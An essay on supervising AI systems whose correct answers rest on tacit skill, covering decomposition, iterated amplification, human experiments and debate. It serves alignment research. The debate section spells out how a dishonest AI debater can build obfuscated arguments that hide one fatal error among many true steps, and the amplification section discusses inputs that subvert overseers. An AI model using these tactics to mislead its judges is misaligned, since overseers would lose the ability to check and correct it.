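# Overseeing AI claims that rest on observed patterns or tacit skill instead of an argument

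## Claims with a derivation and claims without one

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on questions where the system knows more than its supervisor. The usual way to train and check a system is to have people rate its answers, but when those people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, their ratings reward whatever looks good to them. Researchers have proposed ways to help the supervisor, such as splitting a hard question into easier ones or having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. They call this oversight "scalable" because they hope such help will keep up as the systems improve.

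Most of these proposals assume that a correct answer rests on reasons someone can extract and inspect. But an AI system may be right because it has learned a pattern from many thousands of examples, and then it may have no steps to show. The overseer is the person or body that must accept or reject the AI's claim while knowing less about the matter than the AI does. What should the overseer base that decision on?

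### A theorem and a hunch

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. He posted a four-page note and the proof's source code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but no paper (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The code is 17 million lines long. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

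They worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out on his blog nine days earlier. First, is the statement right? Alpöge's theorem had to match the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted, so he could not have worded it to suit his proof. Second, does the code compile? Dozens of people built it and got the same export file; Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 175,187 modules and no errors. Third, does the code prove the intended statement? Two independent tools compared the statement it proves with the intended one and found them identical. Fourth, is the proof valid? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. For two of these checkers there is also a mathematical guarantee,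 assuming set theory, that they accept no false proof.

An overseer who knows no number theory can rely on all this. The overseer must still trust a few things that anyone can list, such as the experts who read the definition and the independence of the checkers, but needn't trust Alpöge's competence or Anthropic's motives. The overseer has a derivation, which is a chain of steps from accepted premises to the claim, each of which a person or program can check separately. A derivation need not explain anything, and the overseer can rely on it even if nobody understands it. KIberblick noted in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), after the certification, that nobody had yet understood the proof.

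Suppose a system reads a plan for a machine-learning experiment and predicts that the experiment will fail. The only support it can offer is that the plan resembles thousands of others, most of which failed. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to take such a prediction seriously: researchers develop this kind of intuition through experience, and a language model can read far more papers than any researcher and may find patterns that people miss.

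There is evidence that models can make accurate judgments without giving an argument. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas with known results and trained a small language model to pick the idea that had scored better. When trained only on which idea won, the model picked correctly on 77.1% of pairs it had not seen. A version trained to write out its reasoning first was correct on 71.35%. The two versions differed in other ways too, so the gap of about six points can't safely be attributed to the written reasoning. Still, an overseer who insisted on a written argument would have ended up with the less accurate model in this case. The arguments are also doubtful evidence for the model's picks. The researchers set out to teach it a style of scientific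 argument, partly from GPT-5 samples that they kept whenever GPT-5 had picked the right winner, which doesn't show that the reasoning in those samples was sound.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a wider form of the same ability. Models and 24 human experts chose experiments on eight research problems, and a separate AI system carried them out. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). All eight problems had quick feedback and easily verified results, unlike much research.

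### Why there may be no usable argument

A system that is right can fail to supply a usable argument for quite different reasons, and each calls for different evidence.

An AI's claim may rest on an observed regularity, a pattern that has held in past cases whether or not anyone knows why. Suppose 370 of 400 earlier experiments with a certain setting broke down. The AI may never have counted them, but somebody could. The overseer should then ask for a table of the cases and check which ones were included, who chose them, what the 30 exceptions looked like, and whether the new experiment belongs with the 400. These checks don't require a theory of why the setting does harm.

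The support may also be tacit skill, the ability to judge or do something reliably without being able to state how. An overseer can't ask for a table, because the case may resemble earlier ones in hundreds of faint features at once, none of which has a name. Pressing the system for reasons may just produce a plausible story. The evidence is how well the system performs on similar cases when it commits to its verdicts before anyone knows the outcome.

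A good argument can also be too long for an overseer to read in full, so the overseer needs a check that takes less work. The Riemann proof had this problem, and Lean solved it because every step was in a formal language. An argument in ordinary language that a drug is safe has no such checker, and sampling is a poor substitute. If one step in 10,000 is wrong and the whole argument depends on it, an overseer who checks 100 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Dishonest debaters can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can feasibly locate.

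An AI system's hunch differs from an over-long argument, even though engineers can record every multiplication that led to the verdict. Rechecking the multiplications would establish only that the model returns "will fail" when given this plan, not that the experiment will fail. This is because the numbers in between, unlike the steps of a derivation, are not statements about experiments that follow from earlier statements.

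### Tacit knowledge

The idea of tacit skill goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", an idea he had already developed in the article *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how, and she can keep cycling even if her idea of how she does it is entirely wrong. A doctor learns to recognise a disease at the bedside, not from a textbook's list of symptoms. On Polanyi's account, both rely on many small particulars to attend to something else, the ride or the disease. They perform worse if they turn their attention to the particulars themselves.

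Polanyi's most useful example for an overseer is an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary. They flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which syllables those were, they named the wrong ones. Anyone who judged the subjects' predictions by their explanations would have rejected good predictions. The experimenters had the list of shock syllables all along, so they could write down in a short table what the subjects knew only tacitly.

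Polanyi went further and held that understanding any statement, however explicit, has a tacit part. The Riemann proof gives his view a little support. No checker could decide whether Mathlib's formal definition matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, so people had to read the definition and agree that it did.

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that Polanyi left the subject more mysterious than it needs to be. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, separates three kinds:

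- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone put in the effort.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do and we cannot describe, like balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language, or the sense of how to ride that bicycle through traffic.

*Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's later reply to reviewers, describes relational knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason", because somebody is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins thinks relational and somatic knowledge can in principle become explicit, but collective knowledge cannot, as far as anyone can foresee. The three kinds mostly occur together and feel the same to the person who experiences them.

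Applied to AI, the division suggests why an explanation might be missing. The knowledge may be merely relational, in which case better questions would bring it out, or the system may be withholding it. A neural network's feel for experiments is closest to the somatic kind, though the network has no body. Collective knowledge raises a different difficulty because its standards depend on a community. In Collins's example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. That depends on the people who bake and eat bread, so measuring the loaf can't settle it. Some judgments about research are similar. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learned from citations to judge which ideas have potential for impact, and its skill carried over to later papers and unfamiliar fields.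 This is good evidence that the model can predict what researchers will cite, but it doesn't show whether the cited ideas are right.

Turner (2013) rejects the collective kind in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, arguing that Collins's evidence shows only people interacting, not knowledge that a group holds beyond what its members hold. Collins denies that machines have any knowledge, because they don't share our social life, and *Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) likewise attributes the intelligence to the humans, not the models. An overseer can leave these disputes open, because a system that learned everything from human talk may still forecast experiments well or badly.

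Papers disagree about whether tacit skill is only a table too big to write down, and the disagreement matters in practice. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that tacit skill is more than that. Engineers spent decades trying to turn experts' knowledge into explicit rules for computers, and the paper attributes their failure to the task being impossible rather than laborious. That conclusion seems too strong, because the failure shows only that those methods did not get the knowledge out. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues the opposite, that a language model can study examples of what experts do, infer the steps behind their decisions and write them down for beginners. If that works at all widely, some of the skill now thought impossible to put into words consists of regularities that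 nobody has tabulated yet.

### What a novice can go by

People had to decide whether to believe experts they couldn't follow long before there was AI. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree and has no time to become an expert. He lists five things the novice might use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
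- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the experts' competence, including formal credentials;
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

Goldman was writing about intellectual experts and excluded skilled performers such as violinists and billiards players, though he granted that the line between them isn't sharp. An AI system that is good at sensing which experiments will fail is a borderline case.

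Arguments can help a novice directly if she can follow them, but more often they help indirectly. If one expert keeps rebutting the other and never gets a rebuttal back, this suggests, but doesn't prove, that the first expert knows more. An expert who just states a conclusion gives the novice neither kind of help, so she loses the first item on Goldman's list and has to rely on the other four.

They don't all carry it equally well. Take agreement. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y be two experts who believe it. The evidence from X's belief depends on the ratio

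P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

When Y agrees, the novice may multiply this by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is false).

If Y is just as likely to follow X when H is false as when it is true, this factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence for H. Suppose X believes 80% of the true claims in the field and 20% of the false ones. The first ratio is then 4, so X's belief in H raises a novice's confidence from 50% to 80%. If Y believes true and false claims at the same rates but is fully independent of X, Y's agreement raises her confidence to 94%. If a thousand disciples of X agree only because they believe whatever X believes, her confidence stays at 80%.

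Goldman describes two ways for Y to be independent enough of X. Y can reach H by a separate route, such as another experiment, or Y can listen to X's reasons, look for objections and find that the objections fail. Y can't use the second way if X's claim is unexplained, because there are no reasons to examine. And if ten AI systems return the same verdict after learning from much the same data, their agreement may add little evidence beyond what one of them provides.

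Competence is also harder to appraise when a system cannot state its method. Examiners give a human expert a degree partly because she has shown a command of the field's methods, but they can judge such a system by little except its track record.

Interests matter here, though they were irrelevant in the Riemann case. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A company that sells an AI forecaster has a similar reason to emphasise the forecaster's successes. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) borrows a definition of epistemic authority that requires the authority to be "able, and prepared, to help" the person who relies on it. Under this definition, an authority need not explain itself, but its willingness to help must be established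 separately from its ability.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best source of evidence. He gives the example of a prediction that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether that was true, but on the day anyone there will be able to. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if the novice never learns what. Novices can also see when an experiment has failed.

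Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can use any of this when they most need it. Judging whether experts are independent enough of one another takes inside knowledge of their field. Even track records can mislead. If new brake pads work well, that is evidence that the mechanic can fit them, not that the car needed them. Levy's main cases are long public quarrels, such as the one over climate change, in which the parties dispute even the record of past successes. An overseer of an AI system is often better placed, because she can test the system on a thousand questions with known answers, provided it has not already seen the answers. A juror cannot do this with an expert witness. Levy's objection still holds where the outcome is decades away or the experts dispute what would count as success.

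## Why splitting a question into steps can lose learned skill

If an AI system can't give an argument for its claim, an overseer might try to have people build one. The question may be too hard for any one person, but perhaps many people could each answer a small part of it and combine their answers, which researchers call decomposition. The idea is about as old as scalable oversight, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) still suggests it for "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. People would check easier subtasks and use those judgments to help supervise the main task. How well this works for an unexplained claim depends largely on whether the smaller questions still capture the skill behind the claim.

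### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned decomposition into a way of training AI. Their proposal, iterated amplification, involves a person, H, and a model, X. One round goes like this:

1. H receives a question Q and writes a sub-question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the sub-question. H reads the answer and writes another sub-question, up to some fixed number.
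3. H uses the sub-answers to write an answer to Q.
4. Engineers train X to give H's final answer when it sees Q alone.

H's time is expensive, so a second model learns to imitate H's part and produces most of the training data.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions she could have answered alone. X learns to answer those. H can then hand the simple questions to X and answer slightly harder ones herself, which X learns to answer too. This works without a list of correct answers as long as H with several copies of X does at least slightly better than X alone. To compare two designs for a city's transit system, for example, H could ask copies of X about usefulness, cost and risks, and those copies could split cost into construction and maintenance.

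The researchers tried this on five toy problems. In one, the model had to say where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. If σ is the shuffle, the splitting rule for an even number of repeats is

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)).

The question of where an item lands after 32 shuffles can be split into where it lands after 16 and where it lands from there after 16 more. Model X learned all five problems almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of splitting per problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and the researchers acknowledged that this leaves open whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

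X learns from pairs of questions and final answers, so it never has to work through the steps itself. It may come to treat each problem as a whole, and the finished model could answer entirely by intuition. But H and her helpers produce those final answers by splitting questions into steps, so if they can't reach the right answer that way, X will learn a wrong one.

Christiano calls the ideal limit of this process HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Ought, a research organisation that studied how people can divide up hard thinking, describes a finite version in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Each worker has 15 minutes and a limited budget of calls to other workers. A worker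 who has to calculate 351 × 5019 might ask others for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, then add their answers of 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019 to get 1,761,669. With no limit on the budget, this arrangement becomes HCH.

### Why each worker should see only a little

So far a worker can read anything that fits into 15 minutes. Christiano thought this was dangerous because a clever argument might persuade a worker to sabotage the whole effort. Using ten copies of that worker wouldn't help, since the same argument would persuade them all. In *Universality and security amplification* he calls such an input an "attack". His remedy, which became known as low-bandwidth oversight, is to show each worker only short messages from a limited set. Longer material is represented by pointers, which are labels such as "#1" that a worker can pass on without opening.

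The argument for this uses a measure of complexity. Imagine a person who picks questions at random by many different methods, and let µ(Q) be the probability of picking Q. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

so rarer questions count as more complex. If the workers can break every question that is complex enough to hide an attack into pieces that are too simple to hide one, no worker ever meets an attack.

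People could test part of this directly. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds would produce about 2 million a year, and Christiano thought a deliberate search would find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random questions would. He felt "pretty safe" assuming that a set of 10⁸ questions contains no attack, and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10³⁰. Sets this size limit questions to short messages. Two arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10⁸ combinations, and eight words allow more than 10³⁰. Ordinary English is more predictable, so the messages could be somewhat longer.

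If a worker can receive only a fixed set of messages, someone could in principle record the worker's response to each one in a table and replace the worker with that table. Whatever the worker knows that doesn't show up in those responses is lost.

The same argument limits how much a sub-question may reveal about the original question. Suppose each question leads to N sub-questions, and half the time the random picker chooses a question and then one of its sub-questions. A sub-question's probability is then at least 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the questions that lead to it. So it is sure to be simpler than the original question if the original makes up less than 1/(2N) of that total. With 16 sub-questions, that fraction is 1/32, so the sub-question has to leave out about five bits of information about the original. "When did it happen?" easily meets this condition because a great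 many questions lead to it. But a skilled judge often needs the context that this rule removes.

### Translating a sentence in fragments

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who discussed these proposals with Christiano at length, suggested translation as a test case. A bilingual person has seen many English phrases with their French equivalents and has learned to predict one from the other. She may be able to use this knowledge only by reading a sentence and noticing what French comes to mind. In that case, she can't split the translation into steps for other people to do, because she doesn't know what steps her mind takes.

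Christiano accepted this and proposed to split the task anyway. No translator would see the whole sentence, and the translations would get worse. After enough rounds of splitting, he wrote, the system might have no knowledge of French and be able only to recommend a dictionary.

He also sketched how workers might rebuild the skill. They would turn the English into a representation of its meaning, then turn that into French. Wei Dai gave him a 20-word sentence to try. A worker would cut it at each of the 19 possible places and ask others what each half might mean. One cut gives "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Other workers would then ask which meanings fit together, look for idioms, apply rules of grammar and search a database for similar constructions.

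Wei Dai chose the sentence because it is subtly ambiguous. It may refer to some of the undisciplined children or mean that the undisciplined children in general couldn't sit still. Christiano conceded that the workers would have to go a lot deeper to find the second reading, and might need a very large database search.

The number of cuts is manageable. There are about 1.8 billion ways to cut 20 words down to single words, but they involve only 210 different phrases, and workers could save their answers and reuse them. The main problem is that the workers have no way to judge how plausible each meaning is. A bilingual reader learns this from exposure, but the workers would need an explicit theory of language, and no complete one exists. Machine translation researchers tried something similar from the 1950s on. They built systems that chained together separate programs for word forms, syntax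 and meaning, but systems that learn from examples eventually overtook these.

Wei Dai generalized this into a warning that, to gain one ability through amplification, a system may first have to acquire another that is harder for machine learning. For example, if an amplified system has to learn linguistics before it can translate, it could fall behind an ordinary system that learns to translate directly.

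Mistakes are also harder to correct in a tree of workers. When a neural network translates badly, training can adjust all the weights that contributed, but in a tree the error might come from any of thousands of small judgments about which reading is more likely. And if linguists are wrong about some concept, every worker may repeat the error. Another participant in the discussion suggested working backwards from the correct translation and asking at each step which sub-answer to change. Wei Dai was not convinced, because these workers, unlike a programmer debugging translation software, can't tell at a glance whether an intermediate result makes sense.

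### Wei Dai's argument and Christiano's reply

The argument applies well beyond translation. Suppose a person has learned a task but can perform it only on the kind of input she learned from. Low-bandwidth oversight never shows her that kind of input, so it can't use her skill, however many copies of her take part. Christiano called this a "tight impossibility argument" and agreed that the group could regain the ability only by relearning the task from scratch.

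Christiano didn't think this defeated the proposal, though. Nobody expected amplification to produce facts about the world, such as French vocabulary, from nothing. It should produce a good policy for handling data, which could work out how to use a large collection of translated sentences and could also consult human translators. He thinks the real test is whether people who had never learned the task would still be "universal", meaning that enough of them working together could become arbitrarily capable, and the loss of one skill doesn't settle that.

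This seems right, but an overseer may be no better off. If the group learns French from data, what it learns may be as opaque as the bilingual's skill was. Christiano acknowledged that the workers might carry out a calculation that predicts well but that no one can interpret. He worried less about not understanding it than about whether it contained something with its own goals. To subvert the system, such a thing would have to reason about how to subvert it. If the workers can decompose the job of finding that reasoning, they can use the calculation safely without knowing why it works. The argument depends heavily on that decomposition, which Christiano offered as a hope that still needed work.

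Christiano also said that a universal reasoner may rely on an intuition "because it works". Workers can ask whether a source has made true statements in the past. So decomposition can handle an unexplained claim by breaking down the case for trusting its source instead of the claim itself.

Wei Dai pointed out a gap in this. Let G be the hypothesis that the source is right in general, and C the hypothesis that it is right only where people can check. Both predict the same perfect record, so

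P(G | record) / P(C | record) = P(G) / P(C).

A thousand more successes would not change this ratio. If someone initially thinks G and C are equally likely, the probability of C may stay close to 50%. Christiano asked why anyone should start with equal odds, and added that C is probably catastrophic only if the source is actively steering towards harm. He may be right on both counts, but then the overseer's confidence in the unchecked cases comes from her starting assumptions, not from the record of successes.

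### Could HCH match Ramanujan?

Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* raised a related problem in early 2019. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results. Many seemed to come from nowhere, but mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them. In one story, a friend read him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task was to find n and a house x such that the numbers to the left of x add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan replied with a single continued fraction that solved every version of the puzzle. He said he had known the form of the answer as soon as he heard the problem.

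The answer for this street is n = 288 and x = 204. It's hard to find, but you can check it easily by confirming that the house numbers on each side of house 204 add up to 20,706.

Zhu took the idea of epistemic domination from Christiano's essay *Towards formalizing universality*. Roughly, an overseeing system A dominates a computation C if someone who learned what both believed would go with A every time. More exactly, let E be that person's expectations, and let E_A and E_C be the expectations of A and C. Then A dominates C if

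E[X | Φ(E_A, E_C)] = E[E_A[X] | Φ(E_A, E_C)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. If A estimates that a bridge will last 40 years and C estimates 60, the person expects 40, because A has already taken account of anything useful that C knows. C may be a program that can't report its beliefs, so A has to dominate every set of beliefs that someone could reasonably read into it. An overseer with this property would be hard to trick, since she would already know about any flaw that the system could predictably exploit.

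HCH would therefore have to dominate an AI theorem-prover that reasoned like Ramanujan. Zhu agreed that people can verify such results in explicit steps but saw no reason to think such steps could reproduce the intuition behind them. The difference matters for results nobody has proved yet, because the overseer would need to be as good as the prover at judging which formulas are likely to be true.

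Wei Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the prover, which means working out how and why it succeeds and then reasoning in the same way. Christiano had assumed that if HCH could simulate a computation with a budget of N, it could dominate the computation with a budget of kN, for some small fixed k. Wei Dai suspected that the required budget could grow much faster, perhaps faster than any polynomial in N, because the workers might have to untangle a convoluted algorithm and invent a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. If N is a million, HCH would need a budget of ten million with k = 10, but a trillion if the required budget grows with the square of N. Another commenter suggested a weaker version, in which the workers reject any computation that they can't understand within kN steps. That would be safer, but the workers would also reject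 correct intuitions like Ramanujan's.

Christiano answered that the overseer doesn't need to understand everything a model does, only what facts it "knows". Linear regression, which fits a simple formula to data, is much easier to run than to replace with a formula designed by hand, yet it probably "knows" nothing that its user doesn't. *Towards formalizing universality* also considers "alien" methods that work without any clean argument in their favour. Christiano thought a universal reasoner would have to learn from their success that they work, and that it would be harder to find out what else their inner workings imply about the world and whether to believe it. The essay also concedes Wei Dai's point about translation, that limiting what people see removes know-how they can use only on large inputs, and that this breaks universality as the essay defines it.

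A later comment under *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* questions the example itself. The street puzzle requires x² = n(n+1)/2, which rearranges to

(2n+1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions. The continued fraction for √2 yields 577/408, which gives n = 288 and x = 204. The commenter thought an experienced mathematician could see the connection within a minute. The commenter also cited Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and believes Ramanujan had worked out every step. If Berndt is right, Ramanujan's knowledge was partly what Collins calls relational, meaning he could have explained more than he did. That makes him a weaker example, but a neural network trained on examples may have no such steps behind its answers.

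### What happened when people tried it

Christiano and his critics argued mostly from thought experiments. Ought (2020) tested part of the idea on people, in an experiment by William Saunders, Ben Rachbach and colleagues. Ought used "factored cognition" to mean dividing thinking among people who each have little context, and "factored evaluation" to mean judging an argument that way.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert backed the claim with sub-claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Each judge saw only one step, such as a sub-claim with its quotations, and never the whole review. A claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

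Judges who saw a claim with no evidence guessed correctly on 20 of 51, about what chance would give. With two levels of argument and the most favourable settings, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. So it could catch bad arguments, but it also rejected more than half of the good ones. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers picked the settings after seeing the data. With other settings, accuracy fell to 55%, and judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

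The reasons for the mistakes are more informative than the scores. One reviewer called a film's characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the false claim that they were in high school. Remarks scattered through the review showed that they were older, but no short quotation did. Another review described a series of small indignities in a character's day. No single sentence indicated much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole was positive. Anyone who reads the paragraph picks this up, much as a bilingual reader picks up the sense of a sentence, but a judge who sees only one quotation can't. Ought expected larger trees of claims to help, but its data didn't show whether two levels were better than one.

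Since that experiment, researchers have mostly used language models to do the splitting. *Iterated Decomposition* and similar work in 2023 applied the idea to questions about science. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that splitting a question makes a model's stated reasoning a better guide to how it reached its answer. This helps an overseer read a model's reasons, but it doesn't supply reasons for an answer that was reached without any.

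In two studies from 2026, a model split each question, answered the parts it was confident about and passed the rest to a person. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried this on 191 questions that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was unsure about (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026). People's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that call for a web search, but it didn't rise on three sets of questions about detecting deception. The researchers attribute this to the model splitting up what a conversation was about, when the judges needed to know whether the AI in it was being deceptive. The samples are small, but the explanation fits what went wrong with the film reviews.

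*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on 3,957 questions. With the split version, the majority answer of three people was right 64.5% of the time, up from 62.5% without help. But on the questions that the AI model Gemini got wrong when working alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Those are the questions on which an overseer most needs people. The study compared conditions but did not establish that the help caused the drop. The help may have done so by leaving people little to contribute. On a set of questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in 96% of the sub-answers, so people mostly reviewed its work.

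Christiano later wrote that iterated amplification was unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, though he still expected decomposition to be important in aligning AI. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the supervisors by expertise and keeps the task whole. Specialists identify wrong answers, even if none of them can identify the right one. A cardiologist might look at a patient's whole file and rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. She can apply her learned skill to the full case, but ruling out one answer gives the overseer much less information than a diagnosis would.

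## Debate when the honest side's reason is long experience

Decomposition works only if the people and models handling the small pieces get every important one right. In debate, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, the honest AI system can win by showing the judge a single flaw in its opponent's argument, so the judge might catch a bad argument that is far too long to read. It's less clear what an honest debater can do when it is right because of long experience and has no argument to give.

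### How recursive debate works

In recursive debate, a debater splits its claim into smaller claims that together imply it. The opponent picks the one it thinks is false, the first debater splits that one, and they continue until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to decide. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large piece of software. A second system reviews the code and objects that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first system traces through the function and cites the documentation of a library it uses. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of that library. The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up a version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

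Halving an argument of 1,024 steps ten times leaves one step, so the judge has to decide only that step instead of all 1,024. If the original claim is false and the smaller claims imply it, at least one of them must be false. An opponent that can tell which one is false at each split can keep choosing it until it reaches a step that the judge can see is wrong. If the claim is true and every step is sound, the opponent ends up attacking a true step whichever parts it picks.

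All this requires an opponent that can locate the flaw. The 2018 proposal guaranteed such an opponent by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) dropped that assumption, and its honest debater can win with modest computing power even against a liar that uses exponentially more. But a debater has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. In the software example, the first system would have to document how and why every piece of its code works.

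### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems under rules like these. The judges were chosen because they had answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but had got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they could follow an argument but would find the debated problems hard. The dishonest debaters often found a way to win with obfuscated arguments, which contained a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but could say only that each step had a small chance of being the bad one.

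There is a recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks some statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and asserts two things:

(1) A

(2) if A, then F

If A is false, the first assertion is false. If A is true, the second is false, because it leads from a truth to a falsehood. So exactly one of the two is wrong, and someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The liar can then split each assertion the same way. Seven rounds produce 128 statements, of which 127 are true.

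If a dishonest debater's argument has 100 steps and one hidden error, an opponent that can't locate the error has to pick a step at random and will find the bad one 1 time in 100. The other 99 times, the judge examines a true step and the dishonest debater wins, so training on these verdicts would reward lying.

The judge learns very little from any one debate. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that the argument is sound and that it contains one error. After she has checked n different steps and found them all correct, the probability that the argument is sound is

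100 / (200 − n).

Suppose a judge thinks a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one wrong step, and she checks steps at random. Finding one correct step raises her confidence that the argument is sound from 50% to 50.3%, and finding 50 correct steps raises it to 67%. She has to check 95 steps to reach 95%, which saves her little work over reading the whole argument.

Now suppose the honest debater makes the long argument, and all 100 steps are true. The liar replies that there is an error but that it can't find it. The judge again sees a complicated argument, a dispute about whether it contains an error, and a step that turns out to be correct.

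The honest debater's one remaining good reply is to argue that its opponent would be able to find any error, so the opponent's failure to find one is evidence for the argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows, without revealing the factors, that the number isn't prime, and mathematicians can prove that the test works. A liar who says the number is prime can claim that it has no factor below some value X and none above it. Nobody can say which claim is false without finding a factor, which is far too hard. In this case the honest side could explain that errors in a short proof are easy to find, while factors of a very large number are not.

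In the physics debates, the honest side often had no such explanation. One way this can happen, according to Barnes and Christiano, is that the debater knows its argument is checkable but knows this only from "an intuition based on seeing many examples". A reply under their post describes an expert who has solved many physics problems and feels that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean. The expert may be right, but the judge hasn't solved those problems and has no reason to share the feeling. The reply concludes that debate is probably poorly suited to knowledge that comes from patterns in data.

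Even before anyone lies, an honest debater that reached its answer through learned shortcuts has to build the judge a different argument that doesn't use them. Barnes and Christiano give two such arguments about physics. These already had about 30 parts with less than half of each laid out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a part to favour the honest side. The debater may also be no better than anyone else at spotting errors in such an argument, because its skill applies to the original problem, not to the laid-out version.

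### "I learnt this from many relevant examples"

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 essay on the mathematics of debate, describes how a language model may have learned a quick way to answer a question from its training data, while the argument that a person could check is about as long as the training data itself. The essay notes that human judgment and the AI's thinking are both computations, so in principle people could retrace what the AI does with an amount of work that grows only polynomially. This doesn't help much with a hunch, because people could recheck all of a network's multiplications and still not know whether its forecast is true.

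In a comment on the essay, Barnes called "I learnt this from many relevant examples in the training data" a central sort of argument. She saw a reason for hope even in one of the hardest cases she could think of, a system that learns translation from text in a single language, without any paired translations. She suggested that it might be hard to construct a lie there that doesn't contradict itself fairly quickly.

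She may well be right about translation. If a liar gives a word a false meaning, that meaning has to make sense in every other sentence where the word appears, and there may be thousands of them. But a forecast that one experiment will fail is connected to few other claims, so a liar could reverse it without changing the rest of its story. Her suggestion therefore helps most when a judgment is connected to many others that the opponent can ask about.

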